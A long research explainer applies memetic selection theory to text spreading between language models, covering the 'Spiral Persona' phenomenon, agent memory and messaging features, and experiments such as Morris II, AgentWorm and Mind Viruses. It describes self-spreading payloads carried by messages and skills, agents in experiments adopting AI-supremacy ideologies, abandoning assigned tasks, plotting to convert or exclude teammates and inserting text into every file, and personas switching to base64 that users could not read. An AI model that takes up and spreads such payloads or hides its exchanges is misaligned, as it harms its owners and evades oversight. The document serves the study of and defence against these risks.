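# How agent autonomy could intensify memetic selection on language-model text

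## How does text spread between language models when people carry it?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. People post a lot of what the models write, and other people paste some of it into their own chats, where models respond with more text that someone may post in turn. Most passages go through this cycle at most once, but a few do so repeatedly, and people trying to explain why have borrowed much of their vocabulary from evolutionary biology.

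### Memes and selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for units of culture that spread by imitation. A meme is a piece of information, such as a phrase, an instruction or a character description, that one mind or model copies from another. A replicator is anything whose copies resemble it and whose features affect how many copies exist. A good joke is a replicator because its wording leads people to repeat it, but the legal notice at the foot of a company's emails is not, because its wording isn't the reason millions of copies exist.

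Selection is a change in the mix of variants that happens because some leave more copies than others and the copies resemble their originals. Philosophers still argue over the exact conditions for it. The biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses at length, has three conditions: individuals must differ, offspring must on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring.

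The second condition, that copies resemble their originals, is easy to underrate. Suppose people copy each instance of slogan A three times and each instance of slogan B once, and the originals then disappear. Starting from one of each, A makes up three quarters of the slogans after one round and nine tenths after two. Now suppose people remember both slogans so badly that any copy is equally likely to come out as A or B. The number of slogans still grows, but the mix stays at half and half on average, even though people copy A more often. The philosopher Samir Okasha combines the two conditions into one, that the variants that leave many copies must be the same ones whose copies resemble them. Copies need not be exact, as Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued, and a variant can also gain by speed alone, if it leaves the usual number of copies in half the usual time.

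Chain letters meet all three conditions. *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) reconstructs a family tree for 33 versions of one letter, all from between 1980 and 1995. The letter was about 2,000 characters long, with a promise of good luck for people who sent it on and a threat of death for those who did not. People photocopied it until the print grew faint, then somebody retyped it and made mistakes. The 33 versions have 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed author. The sum of money that one person in the letter receives changes from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then to $7,755, perhaps because a typist dropped three zeros. Versions with the same change were nearly always close together on the tree, so copies did inherit changes from their originals. The parts that further copying depended on did not change at all, while unfamiliar names changed most. Of the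 three conditions, Bennett and colleagues had to infer only the differences in copying success, because they had no record of the letters that people threw away.

### Where a model's text comes from

A model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the user has pasted in. After the conversation ends, that text has no further effect on the model unless a person or a program has saved it and gives it to the model again.

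Some of the text in the context window determines which persona the model plays, including its name, manner and stated aims. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters from the text they train on, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Models can still play other characters. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in early 2023, the instructions for its persona, code-named Sydney, leaked to the public. Anyone can now give those instructions to a different model. Researchers gave them to twelve models for the corpus *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), to compare Sydney's fairy tales with those of two other personas.

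An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, store files and send messages without a person prompting each step. In *Mind Viruses*, for example, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used teams of six coding agents that could edit files, run commands and message one another. The agents could also leave notes in a file called MEMORY.md, and they had a last chance to do so before their context was wiped.

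Agents of this kind depend on files for any lasting character. In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own machine, the identity file is called SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, it holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and the program loads it at every session. The agent also writes a daily log and may keep a curated MEMORY.md, which the program should load only in private sessions with the owner. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tell the agent, "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity". A line in the identity file therefore reaches the model each time it starts, but the model may never read a note in an old daily log.

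In the best-documented case of copying between models, the people involved mostly used ordinary chatbots without such files, and they saved and sent the text themselves.

### The Spiral Personas

In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described a kind of chatbot character that she called a Spiral Persona. These characters claim to have awakened, constantly return to spirals and recursion, and encourage their users to do things that create more such characters. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a surge at the start of April. Nearly all of them originated with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eleven months before the surge.

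The cycle can start with a seed, a prompt that describes or evokes an awakened persona. It is usually a paragraph or two long, often with some odd pseudocode around it. A user finds one online and pastes it into a chat. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, a newer model that these users considered less "emergent", about half produced such a persona.

The persona then develops in the chat, often over several days. It acquires a name and a history, and produces long passages about its own awareness and the "ache" of losing everything when a chat ends. Users said that a change on April 10, 2025, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, helped this happen. Lopez doubted that the change set off the surge, which seemed to have begun earlier.

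Next the user posts a long manifesto from the persona on Reddit, with a short preamble in the user's own words, sometimes from an account that had long been dormant. Posts about the account's earlier interests taper off, and before long the chatbot is writing most of its comments. Two such users may answer each other with pasted replies, so that their personas in effect hold a conversation. One pair of personas switched to base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and the users presumably could no longer read what they were pasting. Lopez decoded the exchange. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, her shorter account from March 2026, includes a part that reads like a publicity plan, with three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week. New recruits were to start by pasting an "anchor", which Lopez takes to be a seed, into several AI systems and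 reporting back.

According to CivAI, the user went on to a larger project in about 30 percent of cases. Some wrote, tested and published new seeds. Others compiled what they called spores, collections of text that define a particular persona so that it can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. A spore works much like an identity file, except that a person has to load it. Others founded subreddits, Discord servers and websites where seeds and spores could circulate. When another user finds a seed there and pastes it, the cycle repeats.

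Text can also spread through a slower loop, in which people get it into the training data of future models. This was the stated purpose of many of the manifestos, and it is plausible. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Chatbots then cited the condition to people with medical questions, without enthusiasts having to spread the papers first.

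### What public posts can show

Lopez gathered her evidence by hand, reading hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. She had recorded 115 cases when she published, and she guessed, with little confidence, that the true number was 2,000 to 10,000.

Reading public accounts identifies only people who post, so it misses anyone whose chatbot announces its awakening but who tells nobody. One commenter on the essay estimated that there could be more than a million affected users if they write online as rarely as everyone else does, or about a few thousand if the personas are good at making people post. We cannot tell from the 115 cases which estimate is right. We also cannot tell how many new users one user's posts bring in, which determines whether the phenomenon grows or dies out.

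The posts also leave out most of what happened in the chats. Lopez had few transcripts, and only one, of about 100,000 words, seemed to cover the whole process from seed to project. Even for that one, she could not see the user's custom instructions or earlier chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chat logs, but it studies a related problem, conversations in which users came to hold delusional beliefs. In one case, the user eventually gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and emergence. The pasting step would look roughly like this within a chat, but one person's log does not show whether the text descended from other people's conversations.

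Descent is the weak point of the case. For selection to act on seeds, a persona must resemble the seed that produced it more than it resembles Spiral Personas in general. Models may instead already have a spiral state that almost any mystical prompt can trigger. A commenter on Lopez's essay compared this possibility to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold. Hardly any information passes between the proteins, because they could already fold that way.

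A fair amount of evidence suggests that models produce these personas independently. Lopez wrote that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, and that GPT-4o would produce the spiral themes with little goading. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they had not copied them. Another commenter gave two models text from a website that generates New Age nonsense, and both replied in the same mystical style. Lopez also found that many of the subreddits had about ten subscribers and that people seldom posted about any persona but their own, although The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a description of believers working "in tandem" to spread their gospel. In the comments, she allowed that most of the personas might have arisen independently.

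Other observations suggest real inheritance. One user noticed that a seed they had written for Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked only with a line forbidding the model to respond until it could "SEE"; without the line, Claude remarked that something was odd and declined the role. Another had a persona condense itself into a short "personality sigil" and reported that the sigil brought back the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models trained to reason at length before answering tended to drop it. These are single informal trials, and the second comes from someone who later recognised many signs of mania in their own behaviour during that period. Still, they suggest that the spirals and the talk of awakening probably come more from the models than from any seed. When a user has carried a particular persona's name, history and manner to another company's model, the likely source of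 those traits is the spore.

A commenter called nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the essay left out the people. He compared it to describing Christianity as a strange genre of text that infects its readers, without mentioning what Christians believe. People choose which texts to copy, so an account that ignores their reasons cannot predict which texts will spread. Somebody who believes that a suffering mind has asked for help has an ordinary reason to post its manifesto. One reply held that whether the claims are true makes no difference to how the texts spread. This is correct but does not answer him, since he was asking about belief, not truth. Lopez answered that most of these users took the ideas at least somewhat seriously and felt energised and important because of them, but she had not interviewed any. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues,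 2026) does report interviews with people who had lost touch with shared reality after heavy chatbot use, a group that only partly overlaps with hers.

### The pattern and the persona

Lopez regarded the persona as the entity with agency and the language model as the substrate it runs on. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) argued instead that what multiplies is a pattern of information that can live in both people and models. A man who spends his days posting about the Spiral is a host who has taken up the text and may pass it on, but he is not himself multiplying. Neither is the persona, which Douglas considered a symptom of the pattern, as a fever is a symptom of a virus. Like a virus, the pattern cannot move or act on its own.

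A persona's aims are separate from how well its text spreads. Suppose two seeds each produce a gentle persona that asks only for friendship, but the second persona also tends to mention that others like it are waiting to wake. If users post the second seed more often, it eventually becomes the one most people come across, even though neither persona has lied or schemed. A sincere wish for peaceful coexistence can belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively, and Douglas thinks sincerity may even help it spread. Distress may help too. If people rush to help a persona that seems to suffer, texts that produce such personas will become common, but their being common is no evidence either way about whether anything suffers. Douglas therefore wants people to judge the pattern by its behaviour, including what it does to its hosts, however nice the persona is.

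Two readers raised objections in the comments on Douglas's essay. One held that nothing here is Darwinian, because training shapes a model's weights (the numbers that fix how it responds) and computers copy those weights without error. That is true of the weights, but Douglas's replicator is the text, which people alter all the time. The other reader traced the behaviour to training that rewards engagement, arguing that GPT-4o had learned to give vaguely spiritual nonsense to users who liked it and that the seeds and spores were superficial. This is the prion worry again, and it is the stronger objection. If the weights supply nearly everything, the pattern recurs but very little of it is transmitted. Douglas concedes in a footnote that prions may be the better comparison, since such patterns can arise spontaneously and then spread by reshaping what is already there. His distinction between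 pattern and persona holds either way. It is still unclear how much selection on the text has contributed, and the Spiral cases alone are not enough to settle that.

### What the human relay does

In all these cases, a person acts as a human relay, carrying the text from one model to the next by pasting, posting or sending it.

1. The relay chooses. From a forum full of seeds, or a chat of many thousand words, somebody picks the piece that seems worth passing on. A text that works on every model but bores every reader goes nowhere.
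2. The relay edits. Users added preambles and modest disclaimers, tested seeds and reworked them.
3. The relay pastes. "We are being used as copy and paste bots", one Reddit user joked, in a comment that CivAI reproduces. Lopez suspects that the elaborate call-signs at the start and end of many persona messages exist partly to show the user which passage to copy.
4. The relay pays, in hours above all, and in subscription fees where the model is not free. There is a social price too. Moderators of ordinary subreddits soon shut the posts down, and users who wanted to carry on had to set up forums of their own.
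5. The relay stops. Some people gave up when they caught the chatbot in a blatant lie. One had believed for six months, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged what the ChatGPT persona had been claiming; another apologised on Reddit for every post. About half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting spiral material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, and Lopez thought the retirement the likely cause of the wider decline, although the model came back within days. The old seeds may still be online, but none of them reaches another model until somebody decides to paste it.

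## What changes when agents can pass text on themselves?

An agent that can write where other agents read can pass on text without a person pasting it. It can do most of what users did for the Spiral Personas, many times a day. Whether more text spreads as a result depends on how well each copying step works without a person and how much of the text survives the copying.

### The agent's cycle

Suppose an agent opens a forum page and finds a persona description with a request to pass it on. Five things have to happen before the description gets its chance with another agent:

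1. The agent meets the text, which enters its context window from a page, a message or a shared file.
2. It accepts the text as something to believe or act on, instead of dismissing it as spam.
3. It stores the text, or its own version of it, in a file that outlasts the session.
4. It wakes in a later session with that file in view.
5. It writes the text to others, and any agent that reads it is at step 1.

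An agent can also accept a text and pass it on right away, within a single session, but then it stops being a host when the session ends.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simplified version of this cycle, which they call the virus chain. The first agent's SOUL.md contained only a payload. The experimenters connected this agent to a newcomer with OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md and an empty MEMORY.md, and the two could choose whether to message each other for a set number of turns. Then both agents lost their context, and a language-model judge read the newcomer's files. Whatever the newcomer had said in its messages, the judge counted it as a host only if its files reflected the payload and contained instructions likely to make it pass the payload on after waking.

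Heylighen's *What makes a meme successful?* described a similar cycle for humans long before such agents existed. It has four stages: a person takes in a meme, remembers it, expresses it, and the expression reaches someone else. Heylighen multiplied the success rates of the four stages to get the meme's fitness, the average number of copies that one copy leaves in the next generation, so a meme that always fails at any one stage does not spread. The agent's cycle needs one more factor, the rate at which saved notes are opened, because an agent can have a note on disk and never open it, whereas a person who remembers an idea already has it in mind.

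Suppose one in four agents that meet a certain text accept it, half of those store it, and four in five of the stored copies are in view when the agent next wakes. The chance that a contact becomes a host is then 1/4 × 1/2 × 4/5, or one in ten. If each host writes four posts and three new agents read each post, it makes twelve contacts and, on average, 1.2 new hosts. The proportions for accepting, storing and viewing cannot exceed one, so a meme spreads only if hosts express it more than once or an expression reaches more than one reader, as Heylighen pointed out for his own version of this calculation.

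### What each ability takes over

Letting agents post automates the writing step. A Spiral user had to pick a passage out of a long chat, add a preamble and publish it under their own name. An agent with an account on a site such as Moltbook, a social network for agents, can do all of this in one action, and many other agents may read the result. This removes the human publisher, who also decided whether the passage was worth anyone's time.

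Messaging automates the writing step too, and also the meeting step, because the text appears in the recipient's context without the recipient looking for it. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes this in the company's coding agent. Claude can list a user's other sessions and, without being asked, send one of them a message "instead of you copy-pasting between terminals". If the other session is idle, the message makes it start working.

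Claude Code's channel between sessions would spread memes poorly, partly because it connects only sessions that belong to the same user. Claude Code also limits message size, blocks rapid bursts, and tells the receiving Claude that the message came from another session, not the user. It instructs that Claude never to change its permission settings or standing instructions because another session asked, which discourages the most direct way for a message to get into something like an identity file. OpenClaw has comparable limits. According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, an agent can by default see only its current session and the sub-agents it has started from there, and after a message two agents can keep replying to each other for five turns, or twenty at most.

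Agent memory automates storing a spore and reactivating it in a new session. In the Spiral cases, the user saved the spore and pasted it into a new chat. OpenClaw automatically loads the agent's files at the start of each session, but it trims large ones, according to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, so the agent may not see a payload near the end of a long file.

OpenClaw also wakes the agent on a schedule, which it calls a heartbeat, every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. In Hermes Agent, a similar program, the minimum interval is 60 seconds, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. Whether the agent sees a payload when it wakes can depend on which file holds it. An owner can save money by having heartbeats load only a short checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, which leaves SOUL.md out of the agent's instructions. A line in the checklist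 would be there every time, and the agent can edit the checklist if somebody asks it to. However, the default heartbeat prompt tells the agent not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats.

When an agent can prompt other models, no person has to open a fresh chat and paste in a seed. An OpenClaw agent can start a sub-agent and write its task. Normally the sub-agent gets only that task, but the parent can also pass on the transcript of its own conversation, including any payload it had met and dismissed. Sub-agents at the bottom of the hierarchy have no tools for starting or messaging other sessions, so with the default settings this route ends after one hop.

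When an agent passes text on, its owner still pays for the model's use but no longer has to spend time relaying the text. Each heartbeat is a full turn of the model. According to OpenClaw, resending a long conversation uses about 100,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and providers bill for), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a fresh session. Stopping the spread also takes more effort. A person who relays text can end a chain by losing interest and doing nothing, whereas an agent's owner has to notice what the agent is passing on and then switch off the heartbeat or delete the file.

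### How many contacts a text needs

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that one host produces. If a host makes c contacts with new agents in one generation, and each contact has a chance p of becoming a host, then

R = c × p

R is above 1 when c, the number of others an agent interacts with, is larger than 1/p. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that a text with infection probability p tends to spread exponentially above this threshold. In the invented example, p is one in ten, so a host needs more than ten contacts for R to exceed 1. With twelve contacts R is 1.2, and with nine it is 0.9.

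*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to unsafe plans that one agent picks up from another, and treats the number of contacts, c, as a rate multiplied by a length of time. An agent that reaches three new agents a day and carries the text for four days makes twelve contacts. Posting and messaging raise the daily rate, and memory increases the number of days. If the agent's owner resets it after two days, it makes only six contacts, and R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Wu and colleagues also distinguish a channel from a contact. A shared folder that ten thousand agents could open adds nothing to c until one of them reads the file.

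R is an average, so a text with an R above 1 can still die out by chance. If the twelve contacts in the example succeed or fail independently, all twelve fail about 28 percent of the time. When later generations are included, a text with an R of 1.2 that starts from a single host dies out about two times in three.

A text with an R below 1 can still reach a fair number of agents before it disappears. With an R of 0.9, a single initial host leads to ten hosts on average, including itself. If a hundred new hosts also arose independently in every generation, the text would level off at about a thousand hosts, even though copying alone could not sustain it. A steady population of hosts therefore does not show that R is 1 or more, which matters for anything like the Spiral Personas, which models seem to produce readily without a seed.

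### What speed does

Generation time is the time between one host's taking up a text and the next host's taking it up. A Spiral persona often developed over several days before its user posted anything, so one generation a week is a reasonable guess for human relays. Suppose, again as an invention, that agents manage six generations a day, or 42 a week. An agent that wakes every half hour would have eight chances to act in each generation. Starting from 1,000 hosts, and with R unchanged by the switch, three texts would stand as follows after one week:

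| R | Hosts after one generation | Hosts after 42 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | about 2.1 million |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | about 55,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | about 12 |

The first text has multiplied about 2,100 times, whereas it would have grown by a fifth if people had relayed it. The third has only about 1 percent of its hosts left. Automation therefore speeds extinction as much as growth, and a text that would have lasted most of a year among people can disappear in a week. Someone who looks at a fast network on an ordinary day will mostly see the texts that survived, so they could overestimate how contagious the average text is.

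The gap between the two growing texts matters most for selection. With a human relay, the faster-growing one leads by 1.2 to 1.1 at the end of the week, a difference nobody would notice. After 42 generations, the same 9 percent advantage per generation has compounded to a lead of about 39 to 1.

None of these curves can continue for long. Two million hosts require at least two million agents, and passing the text to an existing host doesn't add a new one. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measures R in a population of agents, R drops below 1 as the uninfected agents run out. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Meme fitness* shows the usual result, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

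The table also uses the same R whether the relay is a person or an agent, though there is little reason to expect R to stay the same. If agents write more often but carry the text for just as long, R rises and generation time falls. If they ignore most of what they read, or if other posts crowd the text out, p or c may fall far enough to take R below 1, and the shorter generation time then makes the text die out sooner.

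### The Price equation

A text that spreads to more hosts undergoes selection only if its copies resemble the original. R does not measure this resemblance, since a host counts even if the version it took up is badly garbled. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s covers both spread and resemblance. He meant it for selection in general, not only for genes, so it also applies to texts.

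Take all the copies of a text that exist now and sort them into variants. For each variant i, let

- qᵢ be its share of all the copies,
- wᵢ be the average number of new copies that one copy of it leaves, with w̄ as the average over all copies,
- zᵢ be some property that we can measure, such as 1 if the variant asks readers to forward it and 0 if it does not, with z̄ as the average over all copies, and
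- Δzᵢ be the amount by which the new copies made from variant i differ from it, on average, in that property.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the result in a few lines. The share of new copies that descend from variant i is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. It is a share by descent, so a copy of variant A that has come out as variant B still goes on A's account. The new average of the property is the sum of qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all variants. Subtracting the old average, the sum of qᵢzᵢ, leaves

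Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

which in statistical notation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copying success with the property. It is positive if variants that contain a request to be forwarded leave more copies than variants that do not. E(wΔz) is the average change during copying, with each variant weighted by the number of copies it leaves. The equation thus separates the effect of some variants being copied more than others from the effect of changes made to the text during copying. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that, because of the weights, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change. In the same way, garbling changes the average far more when it happens to a text that everybody forwards than to one that nobody forwards.

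The two slogans from the discussion of Lewontin's conditions, A with three copies and B with one, illustrate both terms. If z is 1 for A and 0 for B, then z̄ is A's share, which starts at half. The average number of copies is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the first term is 0.5/2, or 0.25. With perfect copying, the second term is zero and A's share rises from 50 to 75 percent. If every copy is equally likely to come out as A or B, the second term is −0.25, which cancels the first, so A's share stays at 50 percent even though A is still copied three times as often as B.

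Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield complained that Price's equation is a tautology that can fool people into believing they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, true of any two populations that can be connected by descent, and considers that its strength. He also grants that it does not by itself track a population over many generations. To do that, we must assume something about how w and Δz behave in later generations. The equation cannot predict which slogan an agent will prefer or how accurately the agent will retell it.

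Someone who knows the old mix of variants, the new mix and which copy came from which can work backwards to find how successfully each variant was copied and how much changed during copying. The 115 Spiral cases lack a record of which copy came from which. Agents may leave a better record. OpenClaw's transcripts, for example, identify messages sent between sessions.

### What it means for selection to intensify

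Selection on a text intensifies when differences in copying success change the mix of variants faster, per day or per week, and the change lasts. This can happen through more generations in the same time, larger differences in copying success within a generation, or closer resemblance between copies and originals. The covariance term in Price's equation counts as selection even if copies don't resemble their originals. The stricter usage here requires resemblance, because without it a preference for slogan A would not make slogan A more common.

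The strength of selection depends on the covariance divided by the average number of copies, so more copying alone does not intensify it. If agents copied A nine times and B three times, instead of three times and once, the total would grow much faster, but A would still make up 75 percent of it after the first round. An increase in reach that multiplies every variant's copies by the same factor can therefore raise a text's R above 1 without intensifying selection.

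Autonomy can raise the number of generations, but it may well also lower the resemblance between them. A person who pastes a seed without editing it copies it exactly, whereas Anthropic warns that when a user asks Claude to brief another session, Claude writes the message itself and what it sends varies. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw payloads drift over several hops as each agent put them in its own words. A 1996 text from Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, made a similar point about memes in general, noting that they take only minutes to replicate, while genes need a generation, but that they generally copy much less faithfully.

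In the slogan example, such a trade can leave A with a smaller share in the long run. If people paste the slogans exactly, once a week, A's share is 75 percent after one week and 90 percent after two, and it keeps climbing. If agents instead retell them six times a day, and one copy in ten comes out as the other slogan, A reaches 86 percent by the end of the first day and stays there, because the errors then undo each generation's gain. If four copies in ten come out wrong, A reaches 56 percent within the first day and never rises further. Although people copy at one forty-second of the speed, A's share among them is higher than among the less accurate agents after one week, and higher than among the more accurate ones after two. These figures are also invented, and how often real agents change a text in retelling has to be measured.

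Some automatic channels copy text exactly instead of retelling it. A sub-agent that receives its parent's transcript gets the exact words, and an agent can send a file verbatim, as some of the payloads in *Mind Viruses* included instructions to do. This kind of automation speeds up copying without making the copies resemble the original less, and it would intensify selection on any text that could be copied this way.

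Letting agents pass text on themselves could widen or narrow the differences in copying success between variants. If an agent forwarded everything it read, all variants would get the same number of copies, the covariance would be zero, and faster copying would not produce selection. An agent that obeyed requests to forward and ignored all other text would create larger differences than most human readers do. Without a human relay, people's tastes would no longer affect what gets passed on, so a text that bores people may gain on one that amuses them. That would change which variants selection favours, even if selection became no stronger.

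### A model with people and language models together

Real networks will contain both kinds of relay for some time. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, outline a model of memes in such a mixed population. They argue that language models can copy memes cheaply and quickly and pass them back and forth with people, and that the successful forms no longer have to suit human interests so closely. Their main equation is

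dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of meme i in everything that people and models produce, fᵢ is its fitness (how readily it spreads), and f̄ is the average fitness. Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme j turns into meme i. The first term makes memes with above-average fitness more common. The other two add what meme i gains when other memes turn into it and subtract what it loses by turning into them. This is roughly Price's division in continuous time, where the first term covers differences in how much memes are copied and the other two cover changes during copying.

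People and models differ in how long they retain what they have taken in. The model gives each group a an exposure to each meme, Eᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾, which follows

dEᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾/dt = αₐ(N xᵢ − Eᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾)

where N is the total rate at which new text appears and αₐ is the rate of forgetting. Solé and colleagues set α higher for people, who favour recent material, and lower for language models, which retain it like an archive. To see the size of the effect, suppose that people forget at a rate of 0.1 a day and models at 0.001. Thirty days after a meme has disappeared, about 5 percent of the human exposure is left and 97 percent of the models'. Exposure then feeds back into change:

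Mᵢⱼ = Σₐ βₐ μᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ Eⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

The factor μᵢⱼ measures how close memes i and j are in meaning or wording, and βₐ is the weight of each group. The more of a meme a group has taken in, the more near-variants of it the group produces.

This model is only outlined in a box, without data or a simulation. In its equations, exposure only sets how fast one meme turns into others, and that rate is multiplied by the meme's current share. Once the share is zero, language models' long memory of the meme has no effect. The model therefore cannot reproduce the slow loop through training data, in which a later chatbot repeats a text that people have stopped posting, unless somebody builds that loop into the fitness term. While a meme is still circulating, exposure to it only makes it lose more copies to neighbouring memes.

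The equations also give each meme a single fitness, so they do not distinguish a seed that people love and models refuse from one that both tolerate. They leave out who reads whom, treat a line in an identity file the same as a note that no agent opens, and do not give people and agents separate generation times. If every channel ran ten times faster with the same accuracy per copy, and the rates of change were otherwise fixed, both fᵢ and Mᵢⱼ would rise tenfold and the population would reach the same final mix in a tenth of the time. Automation changes the final mix only if it alters how fast memes spread relative to how fast they change, or which memes are fit.

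Finally, the variables in the main equation are shares, which do not show whether the total is growing. If one counted generations and ignored copying errors, two memes with R of 1.2 and 1.1 would look the same in the equation as two with R of 0.9 and 0.825, because the ratio within each pair is the same. However, the first pair would be spreading through the network while the second was dying out.

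## Can an idea spread from agent to agent in experiments?

The worked examples so far used an invented value for p, the chance that a contact becomes a host. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out how high p can be by giving one model a payload and checking whether other models take it up and pass it on. Their results depend heavily on whether the agent or the software around it does the copying.

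### Copying with and without persuasion

Many programs built on language models save incoming messages and later add the relevant ones to new requests for the model to read. A program that saves an email word for word also copies any payload in it, even if no model finds the payload convincing. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish this from what they wanted to study, which is an agent reading a text, accepting it, and writing it into its own files and messages. A developer can stop the software's copying by changing what the program saves. Persuaded agents, however, can copy a text over any channel they use to write to one another, so stopping them requires changing what they accept.

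In an early test that relied on stored email, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm, a kind of malware that copies itself from machine to machine. They built it in 2024 and called it Morris II, after the worm that hit the internet in 1988. Its payload was a prompt that gets a model to repeat its input as output, so that the answer carries the payload to the next agent, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains. The researchers worked in a laboratory with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* studied the same problem in systems of several cooperating models. Papadopoulos and colleagues class both with attacks in which a shared memory keeps incoming text verbatim.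 They also describe strings that a model repeats as soon as it reads them. These spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else, which its owner would presumably notice.

Tests on OpenClaw agents followed in 2026. Yihao Zhang and colleagues' *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between separate OpenClaw installations, of which more than 40,000 were in active use. It travels through conversations on messaging apps and through skills, the add-ons that agents install from a community marketplace. Installing a contaminated skill is enough to infect an agent, because running the installation instructions puts the payload in the agent's context and files, where it stays. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this work to worms that spread between agent platforms. The researchers tested these worms in controlled environments and reported their findings to the software's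 maintainers.

### A team of six coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026, an idea has to spread almost entirely by persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues first tested this on a software team of six agents, which ran for 30 turns each. Five of them shared a workspace and took coding tasks from a queue. The sixth had a payload as its instructions and only one tool, for sending private messages, so it could not write the payload into the shared files.

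The payloads were ideologies, including concern for the welfare of AI systems and a love of whales. The harmful ones called for the dominance of one country (with versions for China, the United States and Germany) or of AI over people. A language-model judge scored each coding agent's final MEMORY.md from 0 to 3. An agent counted as a host only if its file scored 3, which required clearly advocating the ideology. A note that a colleague often talked about whales would not have been enough. The team had also tried judging whole transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but both gave noisy results.

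In the simpler of two network shapes, the first host could message all five coding agents. The AI-supremacy payload spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2, but not at all among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The AI-welfare payload spread among agents on every model except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write to their memory, apparently because they lacked the skill. The judge checked only the memory file, so the DeepSeek agents would have scored zero even if they had passed the payload to their teammates.

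In the other network, the first host could reach only one agent, which could reach the rest. Few agents took up the payload because it usually got no further than the agent in the middle, though it did in some trials. The experimenters had refined their payloads on the simpler network, which probably made spreading harder in this one. Even so, the high rates in the simpler network are mostly evidence of what one persistent persuader can do to a team it can message directly, and only weak evidence that its converts would convert others.

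Some ideas spread beyond the first host's own conversations. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had started without the idea messaged one another about a whale project and wrote code for it. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. In the AI-supremacy runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents dropped their coding tasks, and pairs that did not include the first host discussed how to convert or shut out teammates who had not joined. One agent wrote a script to insert the text at the top of every file in its folder. If the script had run across the project, software would have copied a text that an agent had first accepted through persuasion, so copying by persuasion and copying by software can follow each other in a single outbreak. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent a command to the server that manages its cloud machine's settings.

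An attacker would gain little by spreading from agent to agent in this setting, because all the coding agents work on one machine and, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, control of a single agent already gives access to it. Spread matters more when only one agent has a particular permission and an outsider can reach that agent only through others.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second setting is the virus chain described earlier, where a payload can reach the next meeting only through an agent's files. Each agent had ten turns, and a pair often exchanged four or more messages.

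If every host met 20 newcomers of its own and half of those became hosts, the third hop alone would take 2,000 meetings. To keep the number manageable, Papadopoulos and colleagues fixed the number of meetings per hop, usually at 20 for their full tests, and divided them evenly among the current hosts. With 20 meetings, ten hosts would meet two newcomers each, while two hosts would meet ten each. The share of meetings at a hop that produced a new host estimates p for that hop.

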